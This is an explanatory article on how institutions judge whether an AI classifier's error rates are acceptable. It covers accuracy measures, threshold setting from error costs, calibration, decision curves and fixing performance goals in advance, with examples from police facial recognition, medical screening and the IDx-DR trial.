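# How institutions decide that an AI system's error rate is acceptable for deployment

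## What an error rate is and who decides about it

Hospitals use AI systems to flag scans that may show cancer, welfare offices to flag claims that may be fraudulent, police forces to flag faces that may belong to wanted people, and armies to pick out people to attack. These systems are classifiers, which give each case a score and sort the cases into flagged and not flagged. All of them make mistakes, so an institution that wants to use one has to decide how many mistakes of each kind it will tolerate. The arithmetic behind that decision is short and is the same for all these institutions. Most of the confusion comes from the phrase "error rate", which can refer to several different numbers.

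### From a score to a flag

Live facial recognition is a convenient example because London's Metropolitan Police publishes its settings. Officers put cameras in a street, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. The software scores how similar the faces are and raises an alert if the score reaches a set threshold. The force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), gives a minimum threshold of 0.64 for a deployment in Ilford on 6 January 2026. An estimated 18,285 people walked past the cameras that day. The software raised 12 alerts, and the force recorded all 12 as correct.

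A lower threshold would have produced more alerts. Some might have been for wanted people the software had missed, and others for strangers who looked like someone on the list. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. As long as the software stays the same, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

### The four counts

Counting errors requires a way to establish the correct answer for each case. The procedure whose result is treated as correct is called the reference standard. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, describes it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the "best available method" for establishing whether a patient has the condition being tested for. It may combine several laboratory tests or include following patients over time to see who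 falls ill. According to the guidance, opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method is best, and the chosen method is sometimes known to be wrong for a fair share of patients.

Comparing the classifier's results with the reference standard puts each case into one of four groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have the condition. The classifier correctly flags 90 of them and misses 10. Of the other 900, it correctly leaves 810 unflagged and wrongly flags 90.

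| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 correct flags | 90 false flags | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 misses | 810 correct non-flags | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from dividing one of these numbers by another.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (in medicine, prevalence) | Share of the population that really has the condition | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
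| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the system flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the system leaves unflagged | 810 / 900 | 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of non-cases that the system wrongly flags (one minus specificity) | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are true cases | 90 / 180 | 50% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged cases that are wrong (one minus positive predictive value) | 90 / 180 | 50% |
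| Overall accuracy | Share of all cases that the system sorts correctly | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |

Computer scientists usually say "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value.

This system has 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity and 90% overall accuracy, and half of the people it flags are the wrong people. There is no trick in the numbers. People without the condition outnumber people with it by nine to one, so a tenth of the large group comes to the same 90 people as nine tenths of the small one. The false positive rate and the false discovery rate both count those 90 false flags, but they divide by different totals, 900 non-cases for one and 180 flagged people for the other. (With a different base rate the 50% would change, even if the classifier did not.)

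An institution estimates these figures for its whole population from a validation sample, a limited number of cases checked against the reference standard. In an FDA example with 220 patients, the test caught 44 of the 51 who had the condition, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and cleared 168 of the 169 who did not, a specificity of 99.4%. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from 74.3% to 93.2% for sensitivity and from 96.7% to 99.9% for specificity. The test might therefore miss as few as 6.8% or as many as 25.7% of patients who have the condition. Much of that width comes from having only 51 such patients in the sample. The EQUATOR Network's *24. Estimates of accuracy*, part of a set of advice on reporting medical research, states that no study ever finds a test's true sensitivity, and that readers should be wary of imprecise estimates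 because they tend towards optimism. Testing more patients would narrow the interval, but it would not correct for a sample of the wrong patients or a faulty reference standard.

### What "90% accurate" leaves open

Consider three systems, each tried on the same 1,000 people.

| System | Misses | False flags | Sorted correctly | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier above | 10 | 90 | 900 | 50% |
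| A system that flags nobody | 100 | 0 | 900 | none, as there are no flags |
| A system that catches every true case | 0 | 100 | 900 | 50% |

Two tests can each be 90% accurate overall even if one of them gives every patient the same result. This is why the FDA discourages developers from describing a test by its overall agreement alone.

The problem gets worse as the condition gets rarer. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. According to the headline of the news story the paper cites, the app is 99.8% accurate "in ruling out cancer". That may mean that 99.8% of the people the app cleared did not have cancer, which is a different measure from overall accuracy.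 In the worked example above, 810 of the 820 unflagged people are healthy, so the mediocre classifier could be advertised as 98.8% accurate in ruling out the condition.

Reports on police facial recognition cameras also use almost the same name for different error rates. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Metropolitan Police gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces. This is in effect a false positive rate, because nearly everyone who walks past a camera is not on the watchlist. South West Londoner, a regional news site, used the force's deployment records to put the "rate of false alerts" at 0.56% in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. Those percentages only make sense as shares of alerts, which makes them false discovery rates. Neither the 0.0003% nor the 0.56% is wrong, although the second is nearly two thousand times the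 first.

The two measures differed sharply in a second London trial, run by the British Transport Police, who cover the railways. Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the force had scanned over 330,000 faces at stations by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones. That is a false positive rate of about 0.0003%, the same as the Metropolitan Police reported, but the false discovery rate was 100% because the only alert was false. Carter (2026) reported in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that the force had scanned more than half a million faces by the end of the trial, still with one false positive and no arrests. One alert is far too few to estimate a false discovery rate, so the 100% is not a forecast.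 The system's sensitivity is also unknown, because it may have missed wanted people or none may have walked by.

So a reader who meets a bare percentage, such as the 90% that journalists reported for Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, needs to ask several things before it means anything:

- 90% of whom? The figure may be a share of all cases, of true cases, of non-cases or of flagged cases. It also belongs to a particular population and may hide differences within it. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's figures involved black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, which is fair for ten cases, but the overall rate would have given no hint of it.
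- Judged by what? If the comparison was with another imperfect test or with someone's opinion, the figure measures agreement, and two methods can agree and both be wrong.
- At which threshold? A sensitivity measured at one setting says little about the system at another.
- From how many cases? "90%" could be 9 out of 10 or 9,000 out of 10,000. The FDA asks for the fraction as well as the percentage, with a confidence interval.

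Medical researchers have a reporting standard for such questions. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, STARD 2015 is a checklist of 30 items for studies of test accuracy, including the test's intended use, the reference standard, the cut-off for a positive result and the confidence intervals. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a minimum version for AI systems. These checklists cover only what a study reports, so a study can satisfy every item even if nobody should use the system it describes.

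### Two decisions, and who takes them

Institutions often fail to separate the choice of a classifier's threshold from the decision about whether the resulting errors are tolerable. Setting the threshold means choosing among the trade-offs available with that classifier. Accepting the error rate means comparing the chosen trade-off with not using the classifier, because even at its best threshold, a poor classifier may be worse than none.

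*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes several common ways to choose a threshold, including requiring a minimum sensitivity, weighing the consequences of a miss against those of a false flag, and matching the number of flags to what the staff can handle. The last method shows most clearly that choosing a threshold is different from deciding whether the resulting errors are acceptable. An office that can investigate only 100 of the 180 people flagged in the worked example will raise the threshold until about 100 remain. This makes the workload manageable but doesn't settle how many of the 100 will be innocent or whether that number is acceptable. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that a decision-maker's threshold reflects how they value each possible outcome, whether they say so or not.

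Someone could reasonably accept an error rate in one deployment and refuse about the same rate in another, as the London trials show. Over the year in which the Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts, its deployments led to 962 arrests, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The British Transport Police had about the same false positive rate but made no arrests.

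A "threshold" can be the score at which a system flags a case, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use "acceptance threshold" for the level of performance a system must reach. A clearer name for that level is a performance goal, meaning a minimum sensitivity, specificity or other figure that an institution fixes before the test. The EU's AI Act also uses "thresholds" in this sense. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A separate paragraph requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", so passing the test does not by itself satisfy the Act. The Act sets no number for either requirement. The Commission's *Article 15* page requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and obliges developers to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use.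 These duties do not yet apply, as an amendment moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" in The National Law Review (July 2026).

Several parties can decide whether an error rate is acceptable, and they have considerable discretion. The developer usually decides first. It chooses the metrics, runs the tests and often supplies a default threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the AI Act also allows most developers of high-risk systems to assess their own compliance.

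The buyer decides what the system is for, which can matter as much as the error rate. In the same paper's example, a melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be good enough with a lower score. In US federal agencies, an official must sign to accept the risk of a high-impact AI system, after a reviewer who took no part in its development has commented. Front-line managers seldom have a formal say in acceptance, but they may well control the threshold or face the workload pressure that leads to changes in it.

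Regulators can act before or after a system is deployed. The FDA wants developers to consult it about a doubtful reference standard before a study begins. In the EU, outside bodies must assess certain systems before sale, and national authorities can fine developers afterwards. Courts mostly act last, after an error has already harmed someone. London officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after mistaking him for a man on a facial recognition watchlist. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. He brought a legal challenge. In 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that a court had found its use of the technology lawful. Such a ruling does not set a threshold, and it does not necessarily mean that the court would have accepted the same errors if the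 decision had been its own.

With so many hands involved, it is possible for nobody to take the second decision at all. The developer ships a default, the buyer assumes that the developer had reasons for it, and a manager adjusts it to fit the staff. Each has touched the threshold, and none has said that the resulting errors are tolerable. An institution that wants to avoid this can take the decision in steps:

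1. Weigh a miss against a false flag, and set the threshold accordingly.
2. Fix the performance goal before the test.
3. Draw a validation sample that can support the estimate.
4. Work out what the measured rates mean at the base rate where the system will run.
5. Look for shift, meaning differences between the cases in the test and those in use.
6. Try a bought system on local cases.
7. Find out how many errors human reviewers really catch.
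8. Control any later change to the threshold.
9. Measure the error rate after launch, and stop if it is worse than the institution agreed to accept.

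## Weighing the two kinds of error and setting the threshold

A classifier's developer can usually show how many misses and false flags each threshold would produce. Choosing between them also requires a judgment, which no test result can provide, about how bad each kind of error is.

### The curve of possible thresholds

In practice, a classifier gives some true cases lower scores than some non-cases, so no threshold can separate the two groups without error. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this point about algorithms that pick out air passengers for extra screening or add people to watch lists. However accurate the algorithm, some dangerous people will score lower than some harmless ones.

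Analysts display the trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name from the study of electronic signals. They take cases whose true status they know, work out the sensitivity and the false positive rate at each threshold, and plot the first against the second. Both rates are close to zero at a very high threshold, where the classifier flags almost nobody, and close to 100% at a very low one, where it flags almost everybody. In between, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, which means that as the threshold falls, catching each extra true case brings more false flags than the one before.

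Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give an illustration from breast screening. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer is above 5% might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. With a threshold of 2%, the figures might be 95% and 50%. Here is what that would mean for 2,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer:

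| Threshold | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 20 | 380 |
| 2% | 95 | 5 | 950 |

The lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and flags 570 more healthy women, or 38 for each extra cancer. The radiologist is equally skilled at both thresholds, and the curve doesn't show whether finding the extra cancers justifies the extra false alarms.

Developers often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it. The area is 0.5 for a classifier that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, and it equals the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case. That makes it useful for comparing classifiers. But the area is the same whichever threshold the institution picks, so a high area doesn't show that the error rates at the chosen threshold are acceptable.

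### A threshold from the costs of the errors

Let p be the probability that a case is a true one, C_FP the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the institution flags the case, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the case alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

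p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This applies the general principle, stated in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), that any classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. Here, the cost of an answer is the harm it causes beyond what the correct decision would have caused.

Suppose a miss is four times as costly as a false flag. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. Taking the cost of a false flag as the unit, a case with a probability of 0.3 costs 0.7 to flag and 1.2 to leave, so the institution should flag it. A case with a probability of 0.1 costs 0.9 to flag and 0.4 to leave. At exactly 0.2 both choices cost 0.8. (A threshold of 0.2 does not mean that 80% of flags will be wrong. That is true only of the cases right at the threshold, and most flagged cases will have higher probabilities.)

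Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to put a price in pounds on a missed cancer. A practical way to find the ratio is to ask how many false flags someone would accept to find one more true case. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Nine of those ten biopsies would be unnecessary, so the doctor treats a miss as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and the threshold is 10%. UroToday's *AUA 2017* (2017), a report on a lecture by Vickers, gives four unnecessary biopsies per cancer as a possible limit for older men and twenty for younger, healthier ones. Those limits correspond to thresholds of 20% and about 5%, so a man with a 10% risk would have a biopsy only if he were in the younger, healthier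 group.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula and notes that the ratio is typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. This is tolerable in a clinic because the patient can take part in the decision. People who walk past a police camera have no say, so the institution has to choose a ratio for them, and they may disagree with it.

The institution also has to decide whose costs to count. Suppose a welfare office loses €5,000 on each fraud it misses and spends €1,000 of staff time on each investigation. Missing a fraud leaves it €4,000 worse off than investigating it would, and a false flag wastes €1,000. If the office counts only its own money, it will investigate any claim with a probability of fraud above 0.2. If an investigation also costs an innocent claimant the equivalent of €3,000 in delayed payments and distress, a false flag costs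 €4,000 and the threshold rises to 0.5. The formula gives a precise threshold in both cases, but the one that leaves out the claimant's losses is much too low.

Running the formula backwards gives the ratio that a threshold implies. An army that attacks people once the probability that they are fighters reaches 90% is acting as if killing a civilian were nine times as bad as sparing a fighter. Its officers might reject any such comparison because they believe they owe a duty to each person, regardless of the totals. That is a serious objection to relying only on a comparison of harms, but the trade-off remains, because any threshold below certainty will sometimes lead the army to attack a civilian.

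The formula assumes only two options, but there are often more. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. They derived two thresholds, one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. A welfare office could likewise set a lower threshold for a flag that leads to a phone call than for one that stops a payment, because the call harms an innocent claimant much less.

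### Calibration

The cost-based rule requires calibrated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if about 20% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 20% turn out to be true cases, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. Many classifiers produce scores that are not calibrated probabilities. For example, the 0.64 in the Metropolitan Police's settings measures how similar two faces are, and does not mean there is a 64% chance that they belong to the same person.

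A classifier can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all the predictions of a good prostate cancer model by ten. This would not change the ranking of patients or the area under the ROC curve, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy. With a threshold of 20%, the altered model would never flag anyone, because its highest possible prediction is 10%. Milder miscalibration happens in practice. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate model that underestimated risk so much that doctors would have done better to biopsy every man in the group.

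Developers can often repair calibration by comparing predictions with outcomes and rescaling the predictions. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* made this adjustment to its model of bleeding after tonsil surgery before assessing whether the model would be useful.

The repair works only for a population like the one in the data. If true cases become rarer, the same score should correspond to a lower probability, so the threshold on the raw score has to change even though the probability threshold stays at 0.2. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) conclude more generally that setting a threshold requires knowing the base rate as well as the seriousness of the errors.

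An institution that has only raw scores can apply the same reasoning to the ROC curve. Swets and colleagues give a formula from signal detection theory for the slope of the curve at the best threshold. With the two costs defined as above, it is

slope = (1 − base rate) / base rate × C_FP / C_FN

At a base rate of 10%, with a miss counted as four times as bad as a false flag, the slope is 9 × 1/4, or 2.25. The institution should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point in the false positive rate raises sensitivity by at least 2.25 points. At a base rate of 1%, each extra point would have to raise sensitivity by about 25 points.

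### Net benefit

To check whether a classifier is worth using at all, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a method that needs only the test data and a threshold probability. It gives one point for each correct flag and takes off a fraction of a point for each false one, with the fraction set by the threshold:

net benefit = correct flags / n − false flags / n × threshold / (1 − threshold)

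Here n is the number of people tested. At a threshold of 0.2, the last term is 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter, because four false flags cancel out one correct flag when a miss is four times as harmful as a false flag.

If a classifier applied to 1,000 people produces 60 correct flags and 120 false ones at that threshold, its net benefit is 60 / 1,000 − 120 / 1,000 × 0.25 = 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. This is as good as finding 30 true cases per 1,000 people with no false flags.

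The classifier's net benefit means little without a comparison to two policies that need no classifier, flagging no one and flagging everyone. Flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero. The net benefit of flagging everyone depends on the base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 people are true cases, it is 100 / 1,000 − 900 / 1,000 × 0.25, or −0.125. The classifier has a higher net benefit than either policy, even though two thirds of its flags are wrong.

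With different costs, the same 180 flags can be worse than either policy:

| A miss is worse than a false flag by a factor of | Threshold | The 180 flags | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally bad) | 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.03 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0 |

The institution would do better to flag no one if the errors are equally bad, and to flag everyone if a miss is 49 times worse than a false alarm. A classifier that gives probabilities would flag different people at each threshold, so its developers should recalculate the counts for each one. Plotting the results against the threshold gives the decision curve that the method is named after.

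Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the best threshold, which they call a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". The institution should first choose a reasonable range of thresholds based on the harms, and then check whether the classifier does better than the alternatives across that range. The tonsil surgery team looked at thresholds from 5% to 20%. They based the upper limit on harm, keeping it below the point at which it would be unreasonable not to intervene. They set the lower limit above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%, which is a weaker reason, because the bleeding rate doesn't affect how much worse a missed bleed is than an unneeded precaution. A threshold below 5% could be sensible for a minor precaution such as closer observation.

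The basic formula also leaves out the burden of running the classifier. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from the formula's result. If the answer is 100, the result for the classifier above falls from 0.03 to 0.02. This adjustment seems especially relevant to surveillance, where the scan intrudes even on people the system never flags.

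### Error caps and capacity rules

Many institutions would rather not state a cost ratio. They can instead cap one kind of error and minimise the other. Swets and colleagues give the example of an institution that accepts a false positive rate of up to 10% and chooses the threshold with the greatest sensitivity within that limit. A cap is easy to write into a contract and to check, and it gives some protection to people whose losses the institution might otherwise undercount.

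A cap on the false positive rate still implies that a miss is some number of times as bad as a false flag, and that number changes with the base rate. Suppose the slope of the ROC curve is 2 where the false positive rate is 10%. By the slope formula, this threshold is best at a base rate of 10% only if a miss is 4.5 times as bad as a false flag. At a base rate of 1%, a miss must be 49.5 times as bad. An agency that keeps the same cap when it moves its system from a population with a 10% base rate to one with a 1% base rate becomes eleven times as tolerant of false flags relative to misses, perhaps without noticing.

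Limiting one kind of error without checking the other can cause serious problems. Swets and colleagues found that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high sensitivity but no false positive rate. Because the sensors were only moderately accurate and the dangers were rare, pilots got a great many false alarms. Officials wondered whether one true alarm in 20 would be enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they were distracting pilots and air traffic controllers.

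An office that uses a capacity rule flags as many cases as its staff can handle, so its error rate is a by-product of its budget. If the office has 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and staff for 50 investigations, it will miss at least 50 frauds even with a perfect classifier. If it has staff for 400, it will investigate at least 300 honest people. If fraud halves the following year and the office still has staff for 400, that minimum rises to 350.

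This rule is reasonable when an office has too few staff to investigate everyone above the cost-based threshold, in which case it should start with the highest probabilities. The rule causes problems when the office has spare capacity and managers lower the threshold to use it. An office can avoid this by treating the cost-based threshold as a minimum. It could then set its working threshold higher when it is short of staff, but would not set it lower to keep staff busy.

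### Thresholds that nobody reconsidered

Swets (1992) found in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that many fields had not adopted even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His examples were HIV tests and inspections for cracks in aircraft. Swets and colleagues revisited both in 2000.

The manufacturers of HIV tests had chosen their thresholds and seem to have published no reasons for them. Two of the tests were about equally accurate by the area under their curves, but one had a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 17%, while the other had 92% and 5%. The first, which had the more lenient threshold, found three more infections in every 100 infected people and wrongly flagged twelve more in every 100 uninfected people. Swets and colleagues could not think of a good reason to approve both in the same settings.

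The tests were first used to screen donated blood, where a false positive means throwing away a usable pint. Clinics later used them to diagnose people, where a false positive meant further tests for someone who was not infected, but the thresholds did not change. The thresholds were also the same across groups whose estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the consequences of each kind of error were the same in every group, the best slope would have been about 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors.

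In the aircraft case, each inspector set their own threshold. During the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians checked them for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, an electrical method. The technicians' false positive rates, the share of uncracked metal they flagged, ranged from zero to almost 100%. Differences in skill explained some of this spread, since average accuracy varied from near chance at some bases to excellent at others, but skill alone would not explain so wide a range. Swets and colleagues concluded that nobody was controlling the thresholds.

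A missed crack can kill a planeload of passengers, while a false flag only grounds an aircraft. Even so, cracks are so rare that a very low threshold would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft. These cases are decades old and don't show how common the problem is today. They still describe well how it arises, when people rely on a manufacturer's default or an inspector's habit instead of making a decision.

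### Is accepting an error rate a value judgement?

Philosophers of science argued about this long before institutions could buy classifiers. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work as scientists. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence.

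Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to decide whether to accept them. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus, which does not specify who will receive the vaccine. The evidence might be strong enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too weak for vaccinating children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will therefore give the wrong answer to either the vet or the doctor. Applying the strictest standard to everyone does not solve this, because that standard is too strict for the monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each decide according to how harmful a mistake would be for their own patients.

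Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

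Jeffrey's reply does not let an institution that must act avoid the problem, and he did not mean it to. He pointed out that someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake cannot arrange to fall only part of the way in if the ice breaks. Similarly, a police officer who is 20% sure must still either make the arrest or not. The institution must either flag the person or not, which puts it in the position Rudner described, whether or not the people who built the classifier are also in that position.

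Jeffrey's argument is more useful as advice to developers. Like the scientist with the vaccine, a company that sells one classifier to many buyers cannot know how much a false positive will harm each of them. It should supply calibrated probabilities and let each buyer set the threshold. A company that supplies only yes-or-no answers at a fixed threshold has made the value judgement for all its buyers, as the makers of the HIV tests did.

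Even a developer who reports only probabilities cannot stay entirely neutral. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Researchers also make value judgements earlier, when they decide how to classify doubtful evidence. If a developer counts borderline skin lesions as cancers when training and testing a classifier, the classifier will give similar lesions higher probabilities, and a hospital that sets its own threshold carefully will still flag more of them than it would have under a stricter definition.

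## Fixing what counts as good enough before the test

After weighing misses against false flags, an institution still has to decide what test result would justify using the classifier. It can require a fixed level of performance, compare the classifier with whatever does the job now, or weigh the overall benefits and drawbacks. It could accept a system under one of these methods and reject the same system under another.

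### Three ways to justify a level of error

The scheme is older than modern AI. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US nuclear regulator, described three ways a society can decide how much risk to accept from a technology: professional judgement, in which technical experts devise the answer; "bootstrapping", which looks for guidance in what people have accepted in the past; and formal analysis, which models the problem and calculates the best decision. The group published a book on the subject, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981.

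The ways of judging a classifier roughly correspond to these approaches. A fixed performance goal usually comes from the judgement of experts and officials, comparison with existing practice is a kind of bootstrapping, and the net benefit calculation in the previous section is a formal analysis.

Fischhoff and colleagues rated the approaches on seven criteria, among them logical soundness, practicality, political acceptability and whether an approach helps people learn from experience. They found that none was a reliable guide, and that each tended to favour particular interests and solutions. The same could happen with classifiers. Experts who set a goal may give little thought to the people the system wrongly flags. Anyone who judges the system by comparing it with existing practice assumes that existing practice is acceptable. A formal analysis needs a figure for harms on which people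 may have no settled view, and whoever supplies the figure strongly influences the answer.

They also concluded that "no single all-purpose number" can express acceptable risk, because accepting a risk is a choice between alternatives. A test that misses 10% of cancers may be worth using if the alternative is no test, but a poor choice if a better one costs the same. They advised combining methods. For a classifier, an institution could formally weigh the possible errors to find out which matter most, compare the system with what it already uses to check that it is an improvement, and use both results to set a fixed goal that the system must meet to pass the test.

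### Writing the standard down first

Whichever method it uses, the institution should write the standard down before anyone sees the results. Someone who hopes to deploy a system and learns that it caught 81% of true cases can easily come to believe, even in good faith, that 80% was always enough. There are usually good arguments for several standards, and once the results are in, the one the system meets tends to look the most reasonable.

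A developer may also be able to choose among several thresholds, definitions of a true case, subgroups and ways of treating missing data when analysing the results. Suppose a system that should fail has a 2.5% chance of passing each analysis by luck. If the developer runs ten independent analyses, the chance that the system passes at least one is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 2.5%.

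A usable standard therefore has to contain more than a percentage. A welfare office might write:

> Version 3 of the system, with its threshold at 0.7, will score a random sample of this year's claims. Two investigators who cannot see the scores will decide which claims are fraudulent. The office will adopt the system only if the lower 95% confidence limit is above 70% for sensitivity and above 95% for specificity. A claim that the system cannot score will count as unflagged.

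Each sentence removes one way to turn a failed test into a pass. The office should also say in advance what happens after a failure, since a standard that managers can waive at the last minute gives little protection.

### A fixed goal: the IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. It analyses photographs of both eyes and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, without a doctor reading the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

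Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten primary care practices across the US. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI system after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the retina. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the professionals' photographs, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

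IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial, so the precautions against making changes midway mattered. The system's software and threshold were fixed before the first patient enrolled. An outside contractor prevented the company from accessing the system, the images and the results until the trial ended. The expert readers and the statisticians could not see the system's output, and nobody analysed the results early.

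Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 819 had both a usable AI result and an expert grading. Their results were as follows:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Published goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Correct results | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Observed rate | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Estimate from the planned statistical model | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

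The two specificity figures differ because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases of disease. They had planned in advance to correct specificity for this.

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals. Its estimated sensitivity was above the 85% goal, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The trial was designed to test against lower thresholds. The hypotheses it was meant to reject, known as null hypotheses, were that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. The trial would succeed only if it rejected both, with a 2.5% risk of wrongly rejecting each.

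The 85% was the alternative hypothesis, which the researchers used to calculate how many patients they needed. They found that if the true sensitivity was 85%, testing 149 patients with the disease would give at least an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 75%.

So three different numbers are involved. The point estimate, 87.2%, is the best single guess at the true sensitivity. The lower confidence limit, 81.8%, is the lowest true sensitivity reasonably compatible with the data. The goal is a figure chosen beforehand, and it means little until someone says which of the other two has to exceed it. With 198 diseased patients, an ordinary binomial calculation gives these pass marks:

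| Standard | Cases the system must catch | Did 173 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence limit above 75% | about 161 (81%) | Yes |
| Point estimate above 85% | 169 (85%) | Yes |
| Lower confidence limit above 85% | about 179 (90%) | No |

A buyer who hears that a system "met its 85% goal" could reasonably assume the last of these. Requiring only that the point estimate exceed 85% is a much weaker test, because a system whose true sensitivity was exactly 85% would pass about half the time. The specificity result doesn't have this problem, because the whole interval lies above 82.5%.

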